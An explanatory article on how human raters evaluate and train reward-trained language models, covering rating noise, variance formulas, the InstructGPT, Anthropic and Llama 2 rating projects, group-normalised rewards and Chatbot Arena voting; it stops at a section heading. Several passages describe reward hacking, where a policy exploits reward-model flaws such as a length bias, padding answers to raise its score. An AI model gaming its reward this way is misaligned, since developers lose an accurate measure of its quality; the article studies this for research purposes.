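# Human evaluation of reward-trained language models: cost, noise and replication at production scale

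## How human raters evaluate a reward-trained model, and where the noise enters

In human evaluation, developers have people judge a language model's answers to learn how good the model is or whether a new version improves on the old one. Developers use these judgments as the reference for their cheaper automated tests. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and two rounds on the same model can give different results.

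Most assistants that companies offer to the public are reward-trained models. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and those that earn a high reward become more likely. Human raters' judgments usually supply the reward, and after training the developer asks people again whether the model has improved.

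### From judgments to a reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. First the developer trains a language model on requests and suitable replies until it can follow instructions. Next come the raters. For each of many prompts the model writes two answers, a rater picks the better one, and the developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number. In a common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two answers' numbers gives the probability of a rater's choice:

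P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Raters should be equally likely to choose either of two answers with the same reward, and should choose an answer that scores one point higher 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward.

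The last step trains the language model itself, now called the policy. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm learns more from prompts whose answers receive widely different rewards. No person needs to read the answers. The algorithm also deducts a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting point. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this penalty keeps the policy close to the training distribution, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy.

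Human raters need to evaluate the trained model because the reward model is an imperfect copy of their judgments. If raters slightly favour long answers, for example, the reward model learns the same bias, the policy drifts towards padding, and the average reward rises while the answers get worse. Raising the reward by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing what the developer wanted to measure, is called reward hacking. Training curves cannot reveal it because they plot the flawed reward. Even researchers who study the problem avoid using human raters where they can. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a set-up, introduced by Gao and colleagues in 2023, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the humans because human feedback is expensive. A company about to release a product has no gold model, so it still needs human raters.

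Some rewards need no human rater because a program can check many answers in mathematics and code. Lambert describes reinforcement learning on these verifiable rewards as the newest part of the training that follows text prediction. Whether an answer is helpful or has the right tone is still a matter of opinion, and training on preferences often relies on a proxy for the true objective and on noisier data.

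### Scores, choices and the people who give them

A developer can ask raters to score an answer against written criteria, for example from 1 to 5, or show them two answers and ask which is better. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), comparing two answers often yields higher inter-rater agreement because it simplifies the task. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which deals with search results, adds that such comparisons are less sensitive to subjective bias. A rater who never gives a 5 and one who often does may still agree on which of two answers is better.

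A head-to-head choice shows which answer the rater preferred but not how good either one is, so even two poor answers produce a winner. If a developer's new model has a win rate of 55%, meaning that it wins 55% of head-to-head judgments excluding ties, the developer still can't tell whether either model is good enough to release. The 55% may also be due to chance unless there are several hundred votes.

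Who rates an answer matters as much as the form of the rating. Paid raters, whether crowdworkers or experts, follow guidelines and judge other people's prompts or conversations. The developer can have several of them rate the same item. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), for example, planned to have five outside raters judge each of 200 dialogues. Users judge their own conversations and know what they wanted, as no outsider does, but normally nobody else rates the same answer, so any disagreement goes undetected. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected, skewed towards severe problems and rarely explained.

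### Four places where noise enters

The simplest aim of a human evaluation is to measure one model's average score. Four things can vary and change that average even when the model stays the same.

The developer could have drawn a set of prompts with more hard ones in it, and the model could have given a better or worse answer to each prompt than the one it produced, since language models choose their words partly at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates these two sources of variance for automated tests. In an example with question difficulty spread evenly between impossible and trivial, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the mean score by a third. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Each extra answer takes some computing time on an automated test, but with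 human raters it also needs a new judgment.

Raters also differ in general harshness, though the size of the difference varies widely between studies. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruiting firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings on nine aspects, and two reviewers working on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the combined score. A recording's batch explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people rated proposals from creative teams, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that pairs of trained raters marking a public collection of essays differed in average severity by only 0.7–1.0% of the score range. Training on an established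 scale may explain the smaller difference, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

The remaining variation comes from the rater's verdict on the particular item, which may reflect a lapse of attention, an odd reading of the guidelines or a dislike of bullet points. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, object to treating all of this as error. If two people count how often a name occurs in a document and get different totals, at least one is wrong, but two people who disagree on whether a remark is sexist may both be reporting their views accurately, and averaging their answers hides a real division. Forcing agreement can make matters worse. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose coders, trained to be consistent, put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series. Judgments of helpfulness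 probably contain both error and real disagreement, and a variance calculation cannot separate the two.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a developer draws N prompts, takes one answer to each, and collects K ratings per prompt from R raters who share the work equally. If the four sources are independent, their contributions add:

Variance of the mean = σ²(prompt)/N + σ²(answer)/N + σ²(verdict)/(NK) + σ²(rater)/R

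Each σ² is the variance in scores due to that source alone. It is divided by the number of independent draws from the source: N for prompts, N for answers, NK for verdicts, but only R for raters. The square root of the total is the standard error, and the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% interval. This method comes from generalizability theory, which has long been used in language testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes the theory as partitioning the variance in ratings among raters, tasks and occasions.

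In an invented example, ratings on a five-point scale have variances of 0.50 for prompts, 0.30 for answers, 0.80 for verdicts and 0.20 for raters. A rater's harshness therefore typically differs from the average by 0.45 points. The table gives each contribution in thousandths.

| Design | Prompt | Answer | Verdict | Rater | Total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 3 ratings each, 10 raters | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 20.00 | 22.67 | 0.151 |
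| 400 prompts, 9 ratings each, 10 raters | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 20.00 | 22.22 | 0.149 |
| 1,600 prompts, 3 ratings each, 10 raters | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 20.00 | 20.67 | 0.144 |
| 400 prompts, 3 ratings each, 40 raters | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 5.00 | 7.67 | 0.088 |

Tripling the ratings per prompt, from 1,200 total judgments to 3,600, barely reduces the standard error because it shrinks only the verdict term, which was already small. Quadrupling the number of prompts helps little more. Dividing the original 1,200 judgments among forty raters instead of ten cuts the standard error by two fifths and requires no extra judgments. If the raters were as uniform as the essay markers, the rater term would nearly vanish and the number of prompts would limit precision. A developer therefore has to estimate each term, for instance in a small pilot, before deciding how to spend the money.

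The rater term is easy to leave out because most software treats every rating as independent evidence. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission by resampling real ratings. In one of their datasets, people had rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of twenty. The researchers compared a simulated model with a deliberately worsened copy. Establishing the difference in accuracy at the usual 5% level took 500 ratings when the calculation ignored who had rated what, and 2,500 when it kept the same raters together across a batch. The researchers also note that three to five ratings per item is standard practice, and that many datasets lack the rater identifiers needed for the correction.

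Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds the same problem with model graders, which are language models used in place of human raters. An error estimate that counts only the test items shrinks as items are added, but the error from the choice of grader does not, so the reported interval narrows and misses the true value more often. In two of Messing's applications, the naive standard errors were 53–70% too small.

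### Same prompts, same raters

Developers usually use scores to find out whether model B beats model A, and much of the noise can cancel in that comparison.

Continue the invented example with two models. If each gets its own 400 prompts and its own ten raters, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is 0.213 points. The observed gap then has to exceed 0.42 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Now let both models answer the same 400 prompts, and let each rater who scores A's answer to a prompt also score B's. A harsh rater marks both down, and the subtraction removes the harshness. Shared difficulty drops out in the same way. If the models find mostly the same prompts hard, with a correlation of 0.8, the prompt variance of the difference is 2 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.20 instead of 1.00. The randomness of the answers and verdicts stays, and doubles because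 there are two models:

0.20/400 + 0.60/400 + 1.60/1,200 = 0.0033

The standard error falls to 0.058 points, so a gap of 0.11 is enough. The number of judgments has not changed.

Miller derives the general rule that pairing lowers the variance of the difference between two models' average scores by twice the covariance of their question-level scores, divided by the number of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2–4 if the tester also averages over many answers per problem. A head-to-head choice is already paired, because one person sees both answers to the same prompt together.

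Cancellation removes only the harshness that a rater applies equally to everything. In the interview study, the stricter reviewer marked 1.40 standard deviations lower on response delay but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, so the harshness would not have cancelled in a comparison of two versions with different weaknesses. In *Too Late to Prune*, all four raters scored every submission, so their very unequal severity cancelled in the comparison of teams. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard agreement coefficient, was still close to zero because it counts different averages as disagreement, although the raters' team scores correlated at 0.35–0.55. Someone who read only the coefficient might have thrown away usable ratings.

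Pairing is also lost when ratings are collected at different times. Zhang and Esposito found that the interviewing agent's raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month from March to August 2026, but the stricter reviewer had joined in May. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, they found that the agent had improved by 0.102 standard deviations a month. They could make this adjustment because one reviewer scored every batch. A company that compares this month's ratings with last year's, from a different team of raters, cannot do the same unless it has the old answers rated again.

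### Regression tests and A/B tests

Because human studies take so long, most checks on a new version use other methods, such as regression tests. A regression test runs a fixed set of prompts before a model reaches users and again after each change, to see whether the new version is worse than the last. Anthropic describes the aim as checking whether the system still handles "all the tasks it used to" and expects a pass rate near 100%, so any drop signals a fault. A program or a model grader usually marks the answers. Fixing the prompts removes prompt noise if the question is only whether the model got worse on those prompts, which leaves only the noise from sampling answers. Prompt noise returns in any claim about other prompts, and Anthropic warns that a test can give false confidence when it does not match real usage.

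An A/B test is a live experiment in which the company randomly assigns users to one of two or more versions and compares outcomes, such as how many users complete their task or return. Random assignment serves the same purpose as pairing in a rating study because, with enough users, the groups have similar requests and temperaments. According to Anthropic, an A/B test takes days or weeks, needs sufficient traffic, covers only changes that the company has deployed, and gives little indication of why the metrics moved. It also measures user behaviour, which is at best an indirect measure of answer quality.

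### What production scale adds

The formula is valid only if the prompts are a fair sample of what the model will face. Such a sample is hard to get for a product with millions of users. Twenty languages and ten kinds of use make 200 combinations, so a set of 400 prompts has only two for each. Translating the same prompts into every language does not solve the problem, because a prompt that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the others. Miller shows this on MGSM, a benchmark that repeats 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent questions gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while accounting for the repetition gave 1.62.

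Because conversations are private, it is difficult even to find out what a fair sample would be. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles identified in the workshops and the literature. Reviewing logs can infringe users' privacy. Suitable measures depend on how a system is used, which makes it hard to set a common standard. Vendors release new features quickly, and human reviewers struggle to keep up as systems spread.

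Ratings also go out of date quickly when a model is updated often. In the interview study, half of a batch's scores arrived about a week or more after the interviews, and the agent's reliability shifted even between recorded software releases. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's current state had grown as large as the biggest change they saw around any release. They call this estimate imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts.

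Rare faults are the hardest to catch. The interviewing agent conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, but only 2,611 were scored in five months. The last, incomplete batch held 35 recordings and no critical failures, so the firm's summary showed a rate of 0%. The adjusted estimate two weeks earlier had been 2.5%, and at that rate 35 recordings would contain no failure about four times in ten. A 2.5% rate would affect about 800 to 2,300 people a week. The problem is greater for a consumer assistant. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, raters who read 2,600 conversations will miss it entirely about three times in four, while a service with ten million conversations a day will produce a thousand cases in that time.

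## Rating models while they train: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, 2022 to 2023

When raters supply the judgments for training, the model they are rating keeps changing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published a detailed account of collecting such judgments for an early assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covers an Anthropic assistant, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers the chat model that Meta released openly. Companies do not always disclose this much. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, found that published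 studies generally use fewer than 20 raters. They think ChatGPT probably needed many more, but the number is not public.

### Choosing the raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, it had them flag sensitive text and rank model answers, and looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which needed an average score of about 6 out of 7. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI kept the team small so that they could talk to every contractor, and they acknowledge that it did not represent the people who would use the model. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

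Meta gave candidates four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics and answer ranking, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria 80% of the time. In the third, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote replies to at least six prompts.

Anthropic selected raters for their writing rather than for agreement. It invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data, and read their conversations with the model. It kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated dialogues, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. Anthropic later added Upwork contractors after similarly light vetting, and it largely let raters decide what "helpful"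 and "harmful" meant.

Screening raters for agreement with the company's researchers makes the data more uniform, but it also selects people who share the researchers' tastes. Anthropic avoided that problem, but by relying on 20 people for most of its comparisons, it risked building their personal preferences into the reward model. Collecting more comparisons from the same people doesn't remove this bias. Having raters choose between two answers corrects for how harshly each rater scores, but not for preferences such as a fondness for long answers.

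### How many comparisons, and how well raters agreed

The three projects counted their data differently. OpenAI trained its reward model on 33,207 prompts, and a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The total is therefore between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs are far from independent, since a contractor who misreads one answer out of nine can get eight pairs wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all pairs from one prompt as a unit.

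Anthropic's raters held conversations and chose between two answers at each turn. Its three datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmfulness. The researchers left out every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest available preference. In the harmfulness task, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the worse answer. As a result, the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, and some early versions of the model recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

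Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. A rater wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one, then marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta kept near-ties, which Anthropic discarded. It also used the marks to train the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two answers when raters found one clearly better.

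| Project | Raters | Data for the reward model | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 screened contractors | Rankings of 4–9 answers to 33,207 prompts | 72.6% among training raters, 77.3% among a separate group |
| Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers chosen for their writing | About 162,000 comparisons | About 63% between researchers and crowdworkers |
| Llama 2 | Annotators who passed four tests | 1,418,091 comparisons | Gwet's AC2 of 0.37–0.55 in the final evaluation |

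The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the projects. OpenAI's percentages measure agreement among raters, while Anthropic's measures agreement between raters and researchers. The Anthropic figure also comes from only about 320 comparisons, which gives it a margin of error of five percentage points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was poor. Gwet's AC2 corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that raters agreed half the time.

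OpenAI's separate group had produced no training data and had not been screened, yet its members agreed with each other more often than the screened contractors did. There is therefore no sign that the screening raised agreement, although it may have served its other purpose of finding people alert to harmful text.

Agreement between raters also limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, a predictor that always names the answer most raters prefer will match a single rater's choice between 72.6% and 84% of the time, ignoring ties. The low figure applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the high one if they divide 84 to 16 on every pair. OpenAI's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors whose ratings they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors.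 The models may already have been at the limit, or more than ten points below it. Several ratings of each pair would have shown which, but Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once to save money.

Some disagreement comes from asking raters to judge two qualities with a single answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they rated the two separately, but only 61.65% when they gave one verdict. Anthropic and Meta both separated the two, while OpenAI asked for one overall ranking. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward and the evaluation measured somewhat different things.

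### The final evaluations

To test InstructGPT, OpenAI took prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, a model the size of GPT-3 trained only on written examples. They also scored every answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific faults. In a direct comparison, they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Because the same contractors had shaped the reward, OpenAI repeated the test with the separate group, whose preferences were similar.

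Preference margins of 0.35 and 0.21 are easy to detect. The checkboxes for faults showed that InstructGPT invented facts less often and followed explicit constraints more often, but faults such as violent content or harmful advice were too rare for a statistically significant difference between models.

Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose the better answer at each turn. It converted the win rates into Elo scores, a scale from chess on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Raters also preferred the assistant about 57% of the time over professional writers whom Anthropic had paid to write good replies. Bai and colleagues warn against reading this result as a measure of performance on real tasks.

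Meta's evaluation was the largest, with more than 4,000 prompts and three raters for each pair of answers. Against ChatGPT, the biggest Llama 2 model won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, a win rate of 52.6% excluding ties. If each prompt counts once, the sampling error is about 1.8 points either way, not including variation from the choice of raters, so the lead is barely distinguishable from zero. The set-up had a larger effect than sampling error. Meta had given ChatGPT the same system prompt as its own model, and when it removed that prompt, Llama 2's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts.

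Agreement among Meta's raters fell towards 0.37 when two models were similar in quality, as in the comparison with ChatGPT, and rose towards 0.55 when one was clearly better. Human ratings were therefore noisiest in the comparisons where developers most need them. Earlier trials with five raters per item had not significantly changed the results or the agreement. Touvron and colleagues also note that the prompts included no coding and that other prompts or instructions could have produced a different result.

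### Ratings of a model that no longer exists

A reward model learns from judgments of answers that one version of the policy produced. Training then changes the policy, which starts to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's data. The earlier judgments are still correct for the answers they covered, but they are of little help in judging the new ones. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this sets rating a model during training apart from most other labelling work, where raters work through a fixed dataset. They also mention an earlier experiment in which one rater disrupted the training by departing from the usual schedule.

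Anthropic had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training and found that the reward model's scores significantly overestimated the gains the crowdworkers saw. Bai and colleagues give three reasons. In the crowdworkers' test, the competing models wrote every reply in the conversation, while the reward model scored a single reply added to an old conversation. Score gaps may also not be additive, so if B leads A by two points and C leads B by two, C may lead A by less than four. The rest of the overestimate came from the reward model's own errors.

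The researchers also tried a test that needed no new ratings. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one of these models and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's flaws. The test can't detect errors shared by both halves, which came from the same pool of raters.

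Anthropic's remedy was to collect fresh ratings continually. For about five weeks it had crowdworkers compare answers from its newest models, added these comparisons to the earlier data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy roughly once a week. It used several versions at a time because reward training narrows the range of answers a policy gives. To test whether fresh ratings helped beyond adding more data, Anthropic trained two policies on equal amounts of data. One used 44,000 comparisons of answers from the earliest model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for fresh ratings, but the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved, so the later ratings may have been better as well as newer.

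Meta did the same on a larger scale. Before each new round of tuning, it collected comparisons of answers from the latest Llama 2 models, and it held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test the reward model. It chose between candidate versions by their reward and used human evaluation only for the major ones. It also included answers from both the new model and its predecessor in the next batch, so the raters' ordinary comparisons also showed whether the new model had become worse.

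Meta's researchers found one regression by examining the model's output. The third version, trained only on the best answers of the second, had become worse at writing rhyming poems. An average over thousands of prompts would hardly have changed, because few prompts ask for rhyme. Training later versions on the best answers from all earlier rounds solved the problem.

New human comparisons became less informative as the models improved. With Llama 2, the share that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the raters' choice 80.7% of the time when raters judged one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time for these near-ties. Anthropic's final reward model was 74% accurate on answers from the earliest model, 70% on a stronger set and 67% on answers from the reward-trained models.

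### How much of a reward is signal

The loss of information can be put in numbers. Suppose that the true quality of a policy's answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a single rating misses the true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the ratings have a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 across answers, and only 20% of it reflects quality. Averaging k ratings of each answer divides the error variance by k:

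Share of signal = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/k)

| Ratings per answer | Error variance | Observed variance | Share of signal | Pairs of answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 20% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 80% | 85% |

The last column assumes that quality and error both follow a normal distribution. If the policy improves until its answers differ by only 0.25, the share of signal in a single rating drops to 6%. Getting back to 50% then takes 16 ratings, because the number needed quadruples each time the spread of quality halves.

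No company rates every training answer 16 times. Instead, the reward model averages out much of the random error by fitting one scoring rule to many thousands of judgments on similar prompts, but it keeps the tastes that raters share. Scoring the same answer again doesn't reduce the remaining error, because the reward model returns the same number each time.

### Normalising rewards within a group

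Many training algorithms have the policy write a group of answers to each prompt and compare them with one another. They subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The subtraction removes the difficulty of the prompt, since an easy prompt that earns every answer a high reward gets no extra weight. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

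Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers an answer's probability. In this invented example, the rewards for the first prompt differ a hundred times as much as those for the second:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, prompt A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2.24 |
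| Rewards, prompt B | 4.97 | 4.99 | 5.01 | 5.03 | 5 | 0.0224 |
| Advantages, both prompts | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0 | 1 |

After division, the two prompts are indistinguishable. This is useful if the small reward differences between the answers to prompt B reflect real differences in quality, because the model then still learns from prompts where the reward varies little. But if the four answers are equally good, the differences are noise, and the algorithm gives them as much weight as the larger differences for the other prompt.

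Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales signal and noise by the same factor, so a group with 20% signal before normalisation still has 20% afterwards. When all the answers are equally good, the division can also cancel the benefit of collecting more ratings. Averaging sixteen ratings per answer reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.25, and the division brings it back to 1.

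Random noise varies in direction from one group to the next, so much of it cancels over a long training run, but a consistent flaw does not. When four replies are equally good, length may be the only thing that separates them, and normalisation then turns a faint bias towards longer replies into a strong push towards padding.

The early projects rescaled their rewards more gently. OpenAI subtracted a constant so that answers written by its contractors scored zero on average, which left the differences between answers unchanged. Meta rescaled its scores to make training more stable, but its reinforcement learning algorithm drew only one answer per prompt, so the rescaling could not magnify small differences within a group of answers to the same prompt. Normalisation in an evaluation usually means correcting for harsh and lenient raters, which neither method does.

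### Dropping prompts whose answers all score alike

If every answer in a group receives the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, though the developer has still paid to generate the answers. Developers commonly replace such prompts with others.

Dropping groups of answers that all receive the same score works well when a program marks answers as right or wrong. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all eight answers right in about two thirds of groups, while one that solves it half the time will get all eight right or all eight wrong in less than 1% of groups. Dropping these groups therefore shifts effort to problems of middling difficulty.

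Rewards learned from human judgments are rarely exactly equal, so the developer has to set a minimum variance for the filter, and the measured variance includes rating noise. With one rating per answer in the example above, the expected variance is 1.00 for a group of equally good answers and 1.25 for a group with real differences. In groups of eight, the measured variance typically differs from its expected value by about half that value, so a threshold could barely separate the two kinds of group. With 16 ratings per answer, the expected variances are 0.06 and 0.31, which a threshold can separate.

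Dropping prompts also changes what the average reward measures, because the set of prompts it covers shifts as the policy improves. A prompt that the policy always handles well drops out of the average. If the developer has excluded it for good, a later failure on it will not show up during training, though a regression test can catch the failure.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A wide spread of rewards can be a problem because some of it is noise, but a narrow spread can be a problem too, even without noise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the reward across a policy's own answers to a prompt. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. If a developer took a perfect reward and squeezed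 together the scores of all the answers the policy is likely to give, without changing their order, accuracy would stay at 100% but the variance would be close to zero.

Training on a reward with low variance is slow because every likely answer scores close to the average, so the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that training can't quickly speed up later either. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward used in training.

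A "gold" reward model again replaced human raters. The researchers trained five imperfect reward models on its labels and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but kept the scores close together. They put all rewards on the same scale and used each to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The imperfect reward models ranked only 59–66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly, but the variance of their rewards was between 0.31 and 0.63, against 0.11 for the perfectly accurate one. True quality rose significantly more slowly under the accurate reward. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

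Across these reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The exact values mean little because they come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to illustrate the point. Accuracy also matters more the longer training goes on. With an imperfect reward, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall again as the policy began to exploit the reward's flaws.

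Dividing by the group's standard deviation should help an accurate reward with a narrow spread, because it enlarges real differences. It does not seem to remove the problem, since Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO. If the reward is noisy, the division enlarges the noise, and the developer can't tell from the rewards alone which is happening.

Reward variance also depends on the language model being trained. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. The reward model that scored lowest on a standard accuracy benchmark produced the highest variance for every language model and the largest rise in its own reward, but that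 rise did not lead to a matching improvement in true quality.

A developer who retrains every week, as Anthropic did, therefore needs to recheck the variance and the accuracy on the current policy's answers. Checking the variance takes only computing time, but checking the accuracy requires new human judgments.

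## Public head-to-head votes: how many ratings a comparison needs

Meta paid people to make 1.4 million comparisons, the largest collection in these early projects. Volunteers have since cast more than 82 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can use many companies' models for free and vote on their answers, according to Arena (2026), the company that now runs the site. The site's ability to tell two models apart depends more on how close the models are and how many votes help compare them than on the total number of votes.

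### One prompt, two anonymous answers

On the Chatbot Arena site, a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only A and B. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can keep chatting with both models before choosing A, choosing B, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, to keep reputation from swaying votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report that they also filter out conversations that mention a model's name or its maker. They built the site around choices between two answers because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one grading scale.

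The site opened in spring 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. About 77% of the votes were on English conversations. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may differ from those of a company's customers. The project later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, according to *Arena (AI platform)*. The company now reports more than 10 million users a month. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts the company's income from paid evaluations at $100 million a year.

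Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model must be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the public leaderboard. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or withhold the score. Arena no longer relies only on votes, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a separate ranking of AI agents that uses measured signals, such as how reliably an agent runs commands on a computer.

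### Turning votes into a ranking

Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so the 240,000 votes of early 2024 would have given each pair only about 200 if the site had spread them evenly. To make better use of them, the site fits the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns raters' choices into a reward, but with one score θ for each language model instead of one for each answer:

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

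The calculation fits one set of scores to all the votes, so votes between models A and C also help compare A with B, provided votes link B to C directly or through other models. A tie counts as half a win for each model. The site shows some pairs more often than others, so the calculation gives each vote on the more frequent pairs less weight.

The leaderboard shows the scores on the Elo scale, where a model with win rate p leads its opponent by 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points. A win rate of 55% is therefore a lead of about 35 points.

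A single score hides differences between kinds of prompt. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the largest Llama 2 chat model on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. Its overall lead would have been smaller if more visitors had asked about films.

### The sample size for one comparison

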